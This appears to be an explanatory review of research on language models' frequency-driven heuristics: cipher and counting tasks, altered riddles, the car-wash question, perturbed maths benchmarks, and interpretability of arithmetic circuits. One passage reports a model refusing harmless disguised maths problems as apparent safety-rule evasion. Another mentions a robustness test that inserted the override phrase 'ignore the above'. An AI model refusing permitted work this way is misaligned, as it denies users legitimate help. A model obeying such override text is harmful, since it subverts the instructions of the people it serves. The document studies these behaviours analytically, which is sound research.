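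One of McCoy and colleagues' coded sentences ended in "a bridge of their owl", and GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". If, for example, "own" is 1,000 times as probable as "owl" in that position, but the coded letters fit "owl" 90 times as well, multiplying the two factors makes "own" about 11 times as probable overall. McCoy and colleagues argue that a model's errors should look as if it calculated these factors separately, but they do not claim that it does. In a set of similar sentences, each with one word changed to an unlikely one, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the more plausible word more often than the correct one.

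Input probability usually mattered less. GPT-4 scored 21% when encoding news sentences in the 13-shift cipher and 11% when encoding shuffled ones. On three other tasks, input probability had no statistically significant effect on its accuracy. The effect was large when GPT-4 had to give public figures' birthdays. It scored 99% for the most frequently mentioned figures and 23% for the least mentioned.

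The 13-shift cipher also allows a direct comparison of the effects of input and output probability. Because the alphabet has 26 letters, shifting by 13 twice returns the original text, so encoding and decoding are the same operation. GPT-4 nevertheless scored 51% when the answer was ordinary English and 21% when it was coded text. This supports the prediction that a model is more sensitive to the probability of its output than to that of its input.

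These findings are comparative. McCoy and colleagues used simple prompts and did not claim that language models cannot do the rare tasks, since prompts that ask for intermediate steps can raise accuracy considerably.

### Reasoning models

A year later, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model (one trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers). In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the same researchers tested it on some of their earlier tasks. The o1 preview did much better than the earlier models, especially on the rare versions. It joined the second letters of words correctly 99.9% of the time, compared with 3% for GPT-4.

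Output probability still had a large effect. On the shift cipher, o1's accuracy ranged from 92% for the most probable answers to 47% for the least probable. This 45-point gap was larger than GPT-4's 38-point gap, although o1 was much more accurate overall.

o1 scored about the same on the common and rare versions of each task, but many of its scores were close to 100%, which could have hidden an effect of task frequency. McCoy and colleagues therefore made two of the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", so that o1 had to compare later letters, it was substantially better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order. On ciphers, it did about equally well with shifts of 12 and 13 when the answer was a probable sentence, but better with 13 when the answer was less probable.

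OpenAI hid o1's intermediate steps but reported their length in tokens. The model used far more tokens to join second letters than first letters, and more for a shift of 12 than for a shift of 13, even where accuracy was nearly the same. On the other three pairs of tasks, token counts hardly differed. For each of the four tasks used to test output probability, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable. The extra reasoning may have helped it avoid errors.

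### Popular names and familiar sentence patterns

A model can also judge by familiarity when it has the information to do better. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked language models questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer, and also asked for the numbers themselves to check each choice against the model's own figures. The models often chose the entity for which they had given the smaller number. Each entity's popularity, its position in the question, and how closely it was associated with the words around it strongly influenced their choices.

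Choosing the better-known name is a heuristic that probably works fairly often, since long rivers tend to be famous. It fails when comparing the Thames with the Lena, a less famous Siberian river that is more than ten times as long. For models with 7 or 8 billion weights, a simple statistical model that used only the three cues predicted the choices better than the models' own numbers did. Unlike these smaller models, models with 32 billion weights relied more on their numbers when those numbers were reliable. As a result, the larger models did better even when a smaller one had more accurate numbers.

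Asking for step-by-step reasoning made models of every size use the numbers more. So at least some of the errors occurred because the models failed to use information they had. However, Lehmann and colleagues tested fairly small models, and their results may not apply to the largest ones.

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied a different kind of familiarity, the link between a sentence pattern and a subject area. A pattern here is a sequence of parts of speech, such as the adverb, verb, name and participle in "Where is Paris located?". If a pattern occurs mostly in questions about geography, a model may learn to respond to the pattern instead of the meaning. In the paper's example, a model answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern but makes no sense.

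To test this, they fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on sentences that linked pairs such as Paris and France. Each type of relation had its own sentence pattern. The 13-billion-parameter version completed 94% of the pairs correctly with the training sentences and 93% when key words were replaced with their opposites. Its accuracy fell to 40% when the pattern came from a different subject area, and to 13% with random words in the right pattern, so the nonsense question about Paris is not typical.

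The experiment's design favoured this result. Its sentences used neutral phrases such as "has a fundamental association with" so that the wording would not reveal the subject. This left the model few other clues to which relation it should complete. Shaib and colleagues also tested existing instruction data, with less uniform results. On a set of tweets to classify as positive or negative, the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 fell from 85% to 48% when the pattern came from another area and the wording used synonyms. On a version of SNLI, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell only from 84% to 81%.

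### Rare programming languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five recent models on "esoteric" programming languages, which are deliberately strange and which hardly anybody uses. Brainfuck has eight commands, Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs read like the script of a play. All of these languages can in principle express any program one could write in Python.

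For each language, the models received 80 programming problems and the language's documentation. A solution counted only if it passed all six of its tests. Sharma and Chopra could not inspect the training data of commercial models, so they estimated how rare each language was from the number of GitHub projects labelled with its name. The table gives the best result from any model and prompting method.

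| Language | GitHub projects | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| JavaScript | 648,084 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

The top models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript, so they could evidently work out the algorithms. In the esoteric languages, adding three solved examples to the prompt raised accuracy by an average of only 0.8 points. The 11.2% came from OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which could run its programs and correct them up to five times. It solved nine problems, all from the easiest 20.

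The difference between the common and the esoteric languages is too large to be chance, but it could also have causes other than rarity. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that the esoteric languages are hard by design. Even adding two numbers in Brainfuck takes a loop that moves one of them into the other a unit at a time, and a good Python programmer would also struggle to write a sorting program that way.

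Among the five esoteric languages, accuracy does not consistently fall with rarity. Befunge-98 has less than a twentieth as many projects as Brainfuck but a higher score, and no model solved any problems in Whitespace, which has more projects than three of the other languages. The scores differ by only a few problems, so they are weak evidence against an effect of frequency, but they don't support one either.

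GPT-5.4 mostly wrote valid programs in Brainfuck and Befunge-98, but many gave the wrong output. In the other three languages, 70% to 100% of its attempts were not valid programs. Its Whitespace programs, for example, often contained visible characters, which the interpreter rejected. Sharma and Chopra conclude that the model had not learned the basic rules of these three languages from the documentation, a separate problem from the difficulty of expressing an algorithm in them.

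### Memorisation, practice or difficulty

Researchers disagree more about what the link between frequency and accuracy means than about whether it exists. One interpretation is that models have memorised common cases and have no general rule. This is right for birthdays, where there is no rule to learn, but harder to establish for the temperature formula. GPT-4 did better at multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 when the prompt mentioned Celsius and Fahrenheit. It may have memorised many pairs of temperatures, or learned the formula but applied it more reliably in its usual setting. McCoy and colleagues chose unusual numbers to make memorisation less likely, but could not rule it out.

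Memorisation of individual items explains some of the other results poorly. If GPT-4 did these tasks by recalling examples of the same operations on the same words, it should have done better with common input words on most tasks, but usually it did not. Its bias towards probable answers requires only some uncertainty about the right answer, not memory of the test items.

Difficulty could also explain the pattern, and McCoy and colleagues tested this most directly with counting. They gave GPT-4 lists of up to 100 words or characters and compared its accuracy with the length of the list and with how often the number for that length occurs in web text. The rank correlation with frequency was 0.84 for words and 0.88 for characters, against 0.70 and 0.76 for length. They then paired numbers that differ by one or two, where one is at least twice as common as the other. GPT-4 was much more accurate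 on the more common numbers, even though a list of 30 items is no easier to count than a list of 29.

In one example, GPT-4 was asked to count letters and answered "30" both when there were 30 and when there were 29. Answering with a common number when unsure is a heuristic, and it fails in the second case. This result, like those for neighbouring cipher shifts, is hard to explain by task difficulty alone.

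GPT-4 was much better at sorting into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order, which is about 150 times less common in web text. Web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well both ways, at 82% and 80%, so reversing an order is not hard for it in general.

A third interpretation is that models do better on frequent tasks because they have had more practice at them, as people do. McCoy and colleagues cite experiments in which people did better on tasks they had practised than on similar new ones. They did not give their own tasks to people, but expected frequency to affect people less, because a person can apply one procedure to every cipher shift. Someone who can decode shifts of 1 and 3 about 80% of the time would presumably not fall to 2% on a shift of 2, so ordinary lack of practice does not explain GPT-4's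 result well.

The comparison with a person fits o1 better. Someone who rarely joins the second letters of words would probably still do it correctly but take longer. Similarly, o1 was nearly always right but used more tokens. On the harder lists and ciphers, though, it also made more errors on the rare version, so longer reasoning did not fully make up for the task being rare.

Researchers could decide between these explanations more easily if they could change how often something occurs in the training data and retrain the model, as Wei and colleagues did with verb forms. Outside researchers cannot do this with GPT-4 or o1. They also cannot count the words in the training data, so they have to estimate frequencies from public collections such as C4.

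## Altered versions of familiar problems, from 2024

Wu and colleagues made whole tasks unfamiliar by changing their rules, for instance by asking for sums in base 9. From 2024, researchers increasingly changed a detail in a single well-known problem and checked whether the model's answer fit the altered problem or the original. They didn't need access to the training data, because a problem that is popular online is very likely to appear in it, probably many times.

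Some alterations, such as new numbers, different wording or an irrelevant extra sentence, leave the method of solution unchanged. Others change the correct answer, so a model that recognises the problem and gives the usual answer will be wrong.

### School mathematics with new numbers

GSM8K is a collection of grade-school word problems that developers have long used to compare models. In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues released GSM-Symbolic, which turns 100 of these problems into templates and fills them with new names and numbers. They reported that models' scores varied between versions of the same problems and tended to be lower than on the originals. Adding one clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer lowered scores far more, by up to 65%. For example, a problem about how many apples someone picked might mention that five of them were small. A model that uses every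 number in the text would subtract five.

Critics, including Desi Ivanova and colleagues, argued that much of the variation between versions could be chance. A model that gets 90% of such problems right has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 points, on a set of 100. Its scores on two unrelated sets of 100 would differ by 5 points or more roughly a quarter of the time. Versions built from the same templates should differ somewhat less, but small drops are still weak evidence. If the new numbers are larger than the originals, the arithmetic is also harder, so a lower score need not mean that the model had memorised the original problem. Neither chance nor harder arithmetic explains the largest losses from the irrelevant clause.

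*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested four models on 4,473 altered versions of the same 100 problems. The alterations included rewording, misspellings, changed formatting and irrelevant sentences, in up to five degrees of severity. A model "collapsed" at the first degree where its accuracy fell below 80% of its score on the unaltered problems. The stronger models handled rewording, misspellings and formatting well. GPT-4o mini collapsed when extra context was added, but Gemini 2.5 Flash handled it without trouble.

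Performance collapsed in all four models when the prompt contained conflicting instructions. A command such as "ignore the above" tests which instruction a model obeys as well as whether it can do the sum, so this failure is not clear evidence of a heuristic. A second shared weakness is a better example. When Golsefid gave a problem an impossible premise, the models tended to calculate an answer instead of pointing out the impossibility, even though they usually noticed when essential information was missing. A problem with an impossible premise still has all its numbers, so it looks like an ordinary one.

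### Alice's brothers and sisters

Another test from 2024 uses a one-line problem. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. Nezhurina et al. (2026), in *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, the journal version of this work, varied the problem without changing its structure or difficulty.

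Most leading models' accuracy varied widely across these versions of the problem. Many scored close to zero on it while doing well on standard benchmarks, and Nezhurina et al. suggest this gap might be due to benchmark questions leaking into the training data. Results on control problems of a similar form ruled out simple trouble with reading the sentence or handling the numbers. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini did clearly better than conventional language models, but their accuracy still varied a good deal.

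The fluctuations show that something irrelevant to the problem affects the answers, but not what it is. They are therefore weaker evidence of a particular heuristic than results from a test designed so that the heuristic gives the wrong answer.

### Riddles without the trick

Riddles allow such a test because their usual answers depend on reading the question in an unusual way. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The standard explanation is that Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the explanation is that Monday comes after Sunday. The heuristic of looking for a trick in anything that resembles a riddle fails on the altered versions.

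Nine models answered each of the 60 items ten times, and 100 adults answered six items each on paper, with no time limit. The models were right on 84.9% of the riddles and 50.7% of the altered versions. People did better on the altered versions, getting 80.5% right, compared with 50.5% of the riddles. Every model did significantly worse on the altered versions, though by widely varying amounts.

| Model | Riddles | Trick removed | Riddles continued almost word for word |
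|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98% | 35% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 86% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 47% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 46% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 43% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78% | 39% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 57% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 74% | 51% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 50% | 10% |

The last column comes from a memorisation test in which Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle's words and asked it to continue the text exactly. Models that could reproduce more riddles also solved more of them (rank correlation 0.88). The better a model remembered a particular riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version, as one would expect if the models often recalled a stored answer. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorised as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still scored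 86% on the altered versions, so a model can memorise a riddle and still solve an altered version of it.

In 90.8% of their errors on altered versions, the models looked for a trick that was not there. In one riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and get one each, because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. In the altered version they catch four fish, so there are four people and the three-person explanation no longer works.

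Someone who took every question literally would do well on the altered versions, so people's high score on them does not by itself show flexibility. A better measure is how much people and models changed their approach between the two kinds of item. People looked for a non-literal answer on 63.3% of the riddles and 11.6% of the altered versions, a difference of 52 percentage points. Models did so on 82.7% and 49.7%, a difference of 33 points. People adapted more, although they often missed the tricks in the real riddles. They scored lower than the models on those riddles, but this is not a fair comparison of ability, because the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle, while the models had memorised many of them.

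The altered items have some faults. Many still end with "How is this possible?", which suggests that they need a clever explanation. One original gives a long phrase about a railway crossing, which contains several R's, and then asks whether the solver can spell "that" without any R's. The altered version asks about T's, and its answer key explains that the word "that" contains a T, so the item still uses the same trick. A few items like this cannot account for a gap of 34 points, and people saw the same wording as the models. Fascendini and colleagues also accepted unusual answers when they were logically valid, such as a horse named Sunday that leaves on a Monday.

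None of the models used an extended reasoning mode, so they might do better if they wrote out more steps before answering.

### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a question spread on social media that asked whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. The company Opper AI later found that only five of 53 models answered correctly across repeated trials.

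Walking to a nearby place is usually good advice, but the heuristic "walk if it is near" gives the wrong answer to the car-wash question. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that the correct answer, "drive", is ambiguous too. A model may give it because it has registered that the car must be at the car wash, or because it prefers driving as the safe answer to any question of this kind. If asked about a trip to the same car wash to buy a gift card, a model that took the car into account would switch to "walk", while one that always prefers driving would still say "drive".

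Li and colleagues first measured how distance affects the choice in seven models with publicly available weights. They asked about the car wash at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and about going for coffee at the same distances. For each question they calculated

*s* = ln P(walk) − ln P(drive),

which is positive if the model prefers walking. At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B had a score of 4.9 for the car wash, so "walk" was about 130 times as probable as "drive". If a model treated the need for the car as decisive, *s* would be below zero at every distance, and the distance would hardly matter.

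In all seven models, *s* instead fell with distance in much the same way for the car wash as for coffee, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97 between the two curves. Needing the car lowered the score by a roughly constant amount. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | *s* at 10 m, car wash | *s* at 10 m, coffee | Average effect of needing the car | First tested distance with "drive" preferred, car wash | The same, coffee |
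|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +5.0 | +13.8 | −4.9 | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.9 | +8.4 | −2.9 | 2 km | 5 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.7 | +4.6 | −2.0 | 3 km | never |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.1 | +0.9 | −2.5 | 10 m | 500 m |

GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models to favour driving in the original car-wash question, and it did so in all six wordings. But needing the car at the destination affected its answers no more than it affected those of Qwen3-32B, which were always "walk". GPT-OSS-120B gave the right answer because its bias towards walking was weak, even when the trip was to get coffee 10 metres away. If the test had used only the car-wash question, the model would have appeared to reason about the car.

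The error is that the curve for the car wash rises above zero at short distances. The slope alone is not an error, because a sensible adviser might also grow more certain of "drive" as the distance increases. The models' curves also sloped in a similar test with prices, where they mostly chose correctly. The researchers attached the start of a final answer to each prompt and read off the probabilities of the two words, so the method captures only an immediate preference, before the models could write out any reasoning.

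To see how common such failures are, Li and colleagues gave 14 models a broader set of 500 prompts. Average accuracy on the 142 basic questions with a hidden condition was 84.2%. It fell to 61.5% when the condition was that some object had to be at the destination, as in the car-wash question, but was at least 81.7% for each of the four other kinds of condition. The failure is therefore fairly narrow. Accuracy also depended on how strongly the question suggested the heuristic. On 19 scenarios that came in three versions, it rose from 70.0% with a strong misleading cue to 84.3% with a weak one.

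### Selectivity on 100 minimal pairs

That set could not show whether the models had noticed the conditions, because its versions without a condition often differed from the originals in other ways. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 minimal pairs. In one pair, the object is a couch, which is too heavy to carry, in one version and a lamp in the other. The two versions never differ in length by more than two words. Five people rated each version, and a pair stayed in the set only if at least four agreed on the best action for each version and that action differed between the two.

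The version with the hidden condition contradicts the heuristic, and the version without it supports the heuristic. Li and colleagues count how often a model chooses the cautious option, the one that would satisfy the condition, such as driving:

- *p*A is the share of cautious choices when the condition applies, where they are right.
- *p*R is the share of cautious choices when the condition has been removed, where they are wrong.

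From these they calculate

selectivity *S* = *p*A − *p*R, and

balanced score = (1 + *S*)/2.

The model's accuracy is *p*A when the condition applies and 1 − *p*R when it is removed, and the balanced score is the average of the two. Claude Opus 4.6 made the cautious choice every time the condition applied, so its *p*A was 1.00. It also made that choice in 18% of the cases without the condition, so its *p*R was 0.18. Its selectivity was therefore 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82, and its balanced score was (1 + 0.82)/2 = 0.91.

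A model that always picks the cautious option has a *p*A and a *p*R of 1, so its selectivity is 0 and its balanced score is 50%. A model that always follows the heuristic has the same selectivity and balanced score. On a test containing only contradicting cases, the first model would score 100% and the second 0%, although neither responds to the condition. HANS and contrast sets avoid this problem by including items with different correct answers.

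The difference between the two ways of scoring is

*p*A − balanced score = ½ × [*p*R − (1 − *p*A)].

Scoring only the contradicting cases therefore overstates a model's ability whenever the model applies an absent condition more often than it misses one that is present. All ten models in the study did this.

| Model | *p*A | *p*R | Selectivity | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
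| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
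| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on the contradicting cases but fourth on the balanced score, and DeepSeek R1 moved from fifth to second. The selectivity estimates have margins of error of roughly 5 to 10 points, so the order of the top five is uncertain, but all five clearly scored higher than GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Scout. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the human raters. The raters' score is probably a little too high, because their ratings were also used to remove pairs on which people disagreed.

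Claude Opus 4.6 behaved similarly in the riddle study. It solved nearly every real riddle but often found tricks in riddles that had none. Here, it never missed a hidden condition but sometimes acted on one that wasn't there. A developer who looked only at hard cases would find almost nothing wrong with it.

The models also still had their original weakness. Averaged over all ten models, *p*A was 0.73 when an object had to be at the destination and at least 0.92 for every other kind of condition. GPT-5.4 made the right choice in 47% of the cases that required an object at the destination and Llama 4 Scout in 28%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were always right. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average. The popularity of the car-wash question may have raised some of these scores,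 since it could have been in newer models' training data.

Li and colleagues collected the answers in July 2026 and had each model choose between two labelled options. A model giving advice in its own words might mention both possibilities, and later models may well score differently.

### Instructions and graders that look better than they are

Paired scoring also changes conclusions about possible remedies. Li and colleagues tested three instructions on four models, telling them to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the twelve combinations reliably improved selectivity, which was telling DeepSeek R1 to break the goal into steps, and the gain was 0.04. Telling models to think step by step changed selectivity by at most 0.013 in either direction.

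Listing the necessary conditions had raised GPT-5.4's overall score by 9 points on the broader set of prompts. On the minimal pairs, however, it left the model's accuracy on the contradicting cases nearly unchanged and made it apply absent conditions more often. A fourth instruction was to imagine that the most prominent thing in the question was unavailable. This raised DeepSeek R1's *p*R by 0.31 and cut its selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53. Its *p*A hardly changed, so testing the instruction only on contradicting cases would not have revealed the harm.

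Automatic graders can make the same mistake as the models. When Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers, they told it about the hidden condition, even for versions where they had removed it. GPT-5.4 marked 95 of 96 correct answers to those versions as wrong. When it saw only the question, the correct answer and the response, it agreed with the actual choices every time.

### Rewording, ciphers and irrelevant passages

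Other tests change only the surface of a problem, and leading models often keep most of their accuracy on those. Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Reveree*, studied reverse engineering, in which an analyst works out what a compiled program does without its source code. They gave nine models from the Claude and GPT-5 families 88 competition challenges, each with a secret text string, or flag, hidden in a program. Models could reproduce flags from the descriptions alone on one of the two collections of challenges, so they must have remembered them, but the researchers found very little recall on the other. When the researchers renamed or paraphrased challenges without changing the difficulty, the models still solved most of the ones they had solved before, which suggests that they had analysed the programs.

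Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, made much larger changes to the text. They used 13 methods to disguise problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. For example, they reversed the letters of each word or wrote the text into a grid in a zigzag. The mathematics stayed the same, and the prompt usually explained how to undo the change.

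GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%, while models with public weights lost up to 53%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mostly because it refused to process the strange text, possibly mistaking it for an attempt to get round its safety rules. Those refusals don't show that the model relies on the usual wording to do mathematics.

The public models' large drops in accuracy are also hard to attribute to a heuristic. These models read text in word pieces, so a disguise that breaks words into single letters makes a problem hard to read, before any mathematics begins. Qwen3-30B solved 16% of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth across the rows of a grid, but only about 1% when the same text ran up and down the columns. Golikov and colleagues also counted an answer as wrong if the model reached its length limit. In a separate experiment, they had models solve several ordinary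 problems in a row, and the public models became less accurate on the last one, so long stretches of earlier work can evidently lower accuracy even when the wording is normal.

Adding an irrelevant passage to a problem can lower accuracy more than disguising the problem does, at least for strong models. For *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), Akimitsu wrote 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems and made a second version of each by adding a passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. Across 38 models, the added passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, and 37 of the models did worse. This is the same kind of alteration as the extra clause in GSM-Symbolic, but on much harder problems.

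The passages lowered accuracy by 17.6 points on the problems that models had rated easiest and by 6.1 points on those rated hardest. Part of this difference arises because models had never solved 42% of the hardest-rated problems, so their accuracy on those could not fall. Still, the pattern is consistent with models treating an apparently routine problem in a routine way. The study has a single author and relied on another language model for grading, though a second model agreed with its marks on 97.6% of a sample. Akimitsu shares the problems only on request, to keep them out of training data, so readers cannot easily judge how misleading the passages are. The passages might also lower economics students' marks.

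These findings are compatible with the riddle and car-wash results. A paraphrased problem still has its usual solution, so a model can do well whether it analyses the problem or recognises its type. A riddle without its trick looks familiar but needs a different answer. A model that does well after rewording therefore doesn't depend on exact wording, but it may still depend on recognising the type of problem.

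### The effect of step-by-step reasoning

Reasoning models are generally more accurate on altered problems, as the Alice variations showed, but they are also more accurate on the originals. Whether reasoning reduces the harm done by an alteration therefore depends on how much accuracy drops from the original problems to the altered ones. Akimitsu sorted the 38 models by whether they wrote separate reasoning before answering.

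| Type of model | Models | Original problems | With irrelevant passage | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default | 17 | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 points |
| Can reason, but not by default | 16 | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 points |
| No reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 points |

The drops are too similar to show any protective effect. Akimitsu concludes that reasoning ability "confers no protection", which is a little strong, because the result leaves room for modest differences. Models that reason by default lost a smaller proportion of their correct answers (17%) than models with no reasoning mode (31%). But the types also differ in other ways, such as age and size, so reasoning may not be the cause.

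Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points with or without the irrelevant passage, so it did not specifically help the models ignore the passage. The explanations also did not make errors easier to spot, because the models had mostly reasoned coherently from a wrong starting point. The final answer followed from the written reasoning in 86% of responses to the original problems and 85% of responses to those with the passage. Reasoning models gave less consistent answers when the passage was present, whereas models with no reasoning mode were more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. Asking a reasoning model the same question several times might therefore reveal some of its errors.

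The other studies give mixed results on whether reasoning helps. GPT-5.4 lost hardly any accuracy on disguised mathematics problems when Golikov and colleagues ran it at its highest reasoning setting, but the public models that lost about half their accuracy were reasoning models too. In the reverse-engineering challenges, more reasoning effort fixed few of the failed attempts. On the minimal pairs, DeepSeek R1 came second and GPT-OSS-120B, also a reasoning model, came eighth. Li and colleagues tested step-by-step instructions in the prompt but left every model at its default reasoning setting, so they did not test whether a larger reasoning budget makes a model more selective.

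## General rules or many narrow ones inside the model

Altered problems can show that a model is not following a particular heuristic, but they don't always show what it follows instead, as with the car-wash question. A model with enough narrow rules can answer any limited set of questions as well as a model with the general rule.

Addition on a clock face illustrates the problem. If the clock has 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add. A program could calculate each answer or look it up in a stored table. If the table were complete, both methods would give the same answers, so testing the answers could not show which one the program used. If some entries were missing, the methods would differ only on those pairs, which a test might not include.

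Researchers therefore also study a model's activations, the numbers it calculates between receiving a question and giving an answer. A pattern in the activations may have no effect on the answer, so researchers test for an effect with causal interventions. They change some activations, for instance by setting them to zero or replacing them with values from another question, and measure how the answer changes.

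### A network that learned to add on a clock face

Clock-face addition, or modular addition, is also one of the clearest cases of a network learning a general method. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others, as a program that looks up answers in an incomplete table would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

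Nanda and colleagues then worked out the method from the network's weights and activations. The network places each number on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. Going past 112 is no problem, because a full turn leads back to the start. The calculation has three steps:

1. Convert each number *a* to cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number.
2. Combine the two numbers with the identity cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and the matching one for the sine.
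3. Give every possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

With *k* = 1, the right answer would score 1 and the numbers next to it 0.998, so the right answer would hardly stand out. The network instead used five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added the scores. With equal weights, the right answer would score 5 and its immediate neighbours about −2.

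Repeating patterns in the weights first suggested this method, and interventions confirmed that the network depended on it. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the predictions much worse, while keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70%. Replacing the network's output with a weighted sum of the five cosine terms also reduced the loss. Since this formula did better than the network itself, it probably captures the network's method and leaves out mostly noise.

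The improvement was less sudden than it looked. For the first 1,400 passes the network only memorised. It then built the general method over about 8,000 passes, while its test results barely changed. Accuracy jumped only when the network lost the memorised answers. The training included a penalty on large weights, and the general method needs smaller weights than memorisation does. Without this penalty or something similar, the network never switched to the general method. Simplicity bias led other networks to a heuristic, but in this task a pressure towards simple solutions favoured the general rule.

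These results come from a tiny network on a task with a single exact rule, and the analysis took a lot of manual work. Other networks may solve the same task differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews follow-up studies in which changing the training settings produced a different mechanism.

Small networks can learn a method for ordinary addition too. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a transformer to add six-digit numbers accurately and worked out its algorithm. They then copied the parts that carried out the algorithm into a new model and trained it mostly on subtraction. The new model used those parts for both addition and subtraction, which suggests that they did more than store particular sums.

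### Arithmetic neurons in language models

Language models trained on ordinary text may do arithmetic quite differently. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four of them, mainly Meta's Llama 3 8B, which gets 97% of additions right when both numbers are at most 300. To find which parts of the model mattered, they gave it questions such as "226 − 68 =", replaced the activations in one part with those from an unrelated question such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the answer shifted from 158 towards 38. In the second half of the model, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to produce the right answers.

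Most of these neurons responded to a simple numerical pattern. One was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to numbers with a particular remainder after division or particular digits. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the important neurons into such types and called the collection a "bag of heuristics".

The table shows how rules of this kind could together produce 158. The first rule comes from the study, and the other two are invented examples of types the study found. Each rule gives one point to every number that fits it.

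| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 when divided by 3 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 218 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

No single rule determines the answer, but only 158 fits all three. The model can apply each rule without doing the full subtraction. For example, subtracting a number that ends in 8 from one that ends in 6 must give a result that ends in 8.

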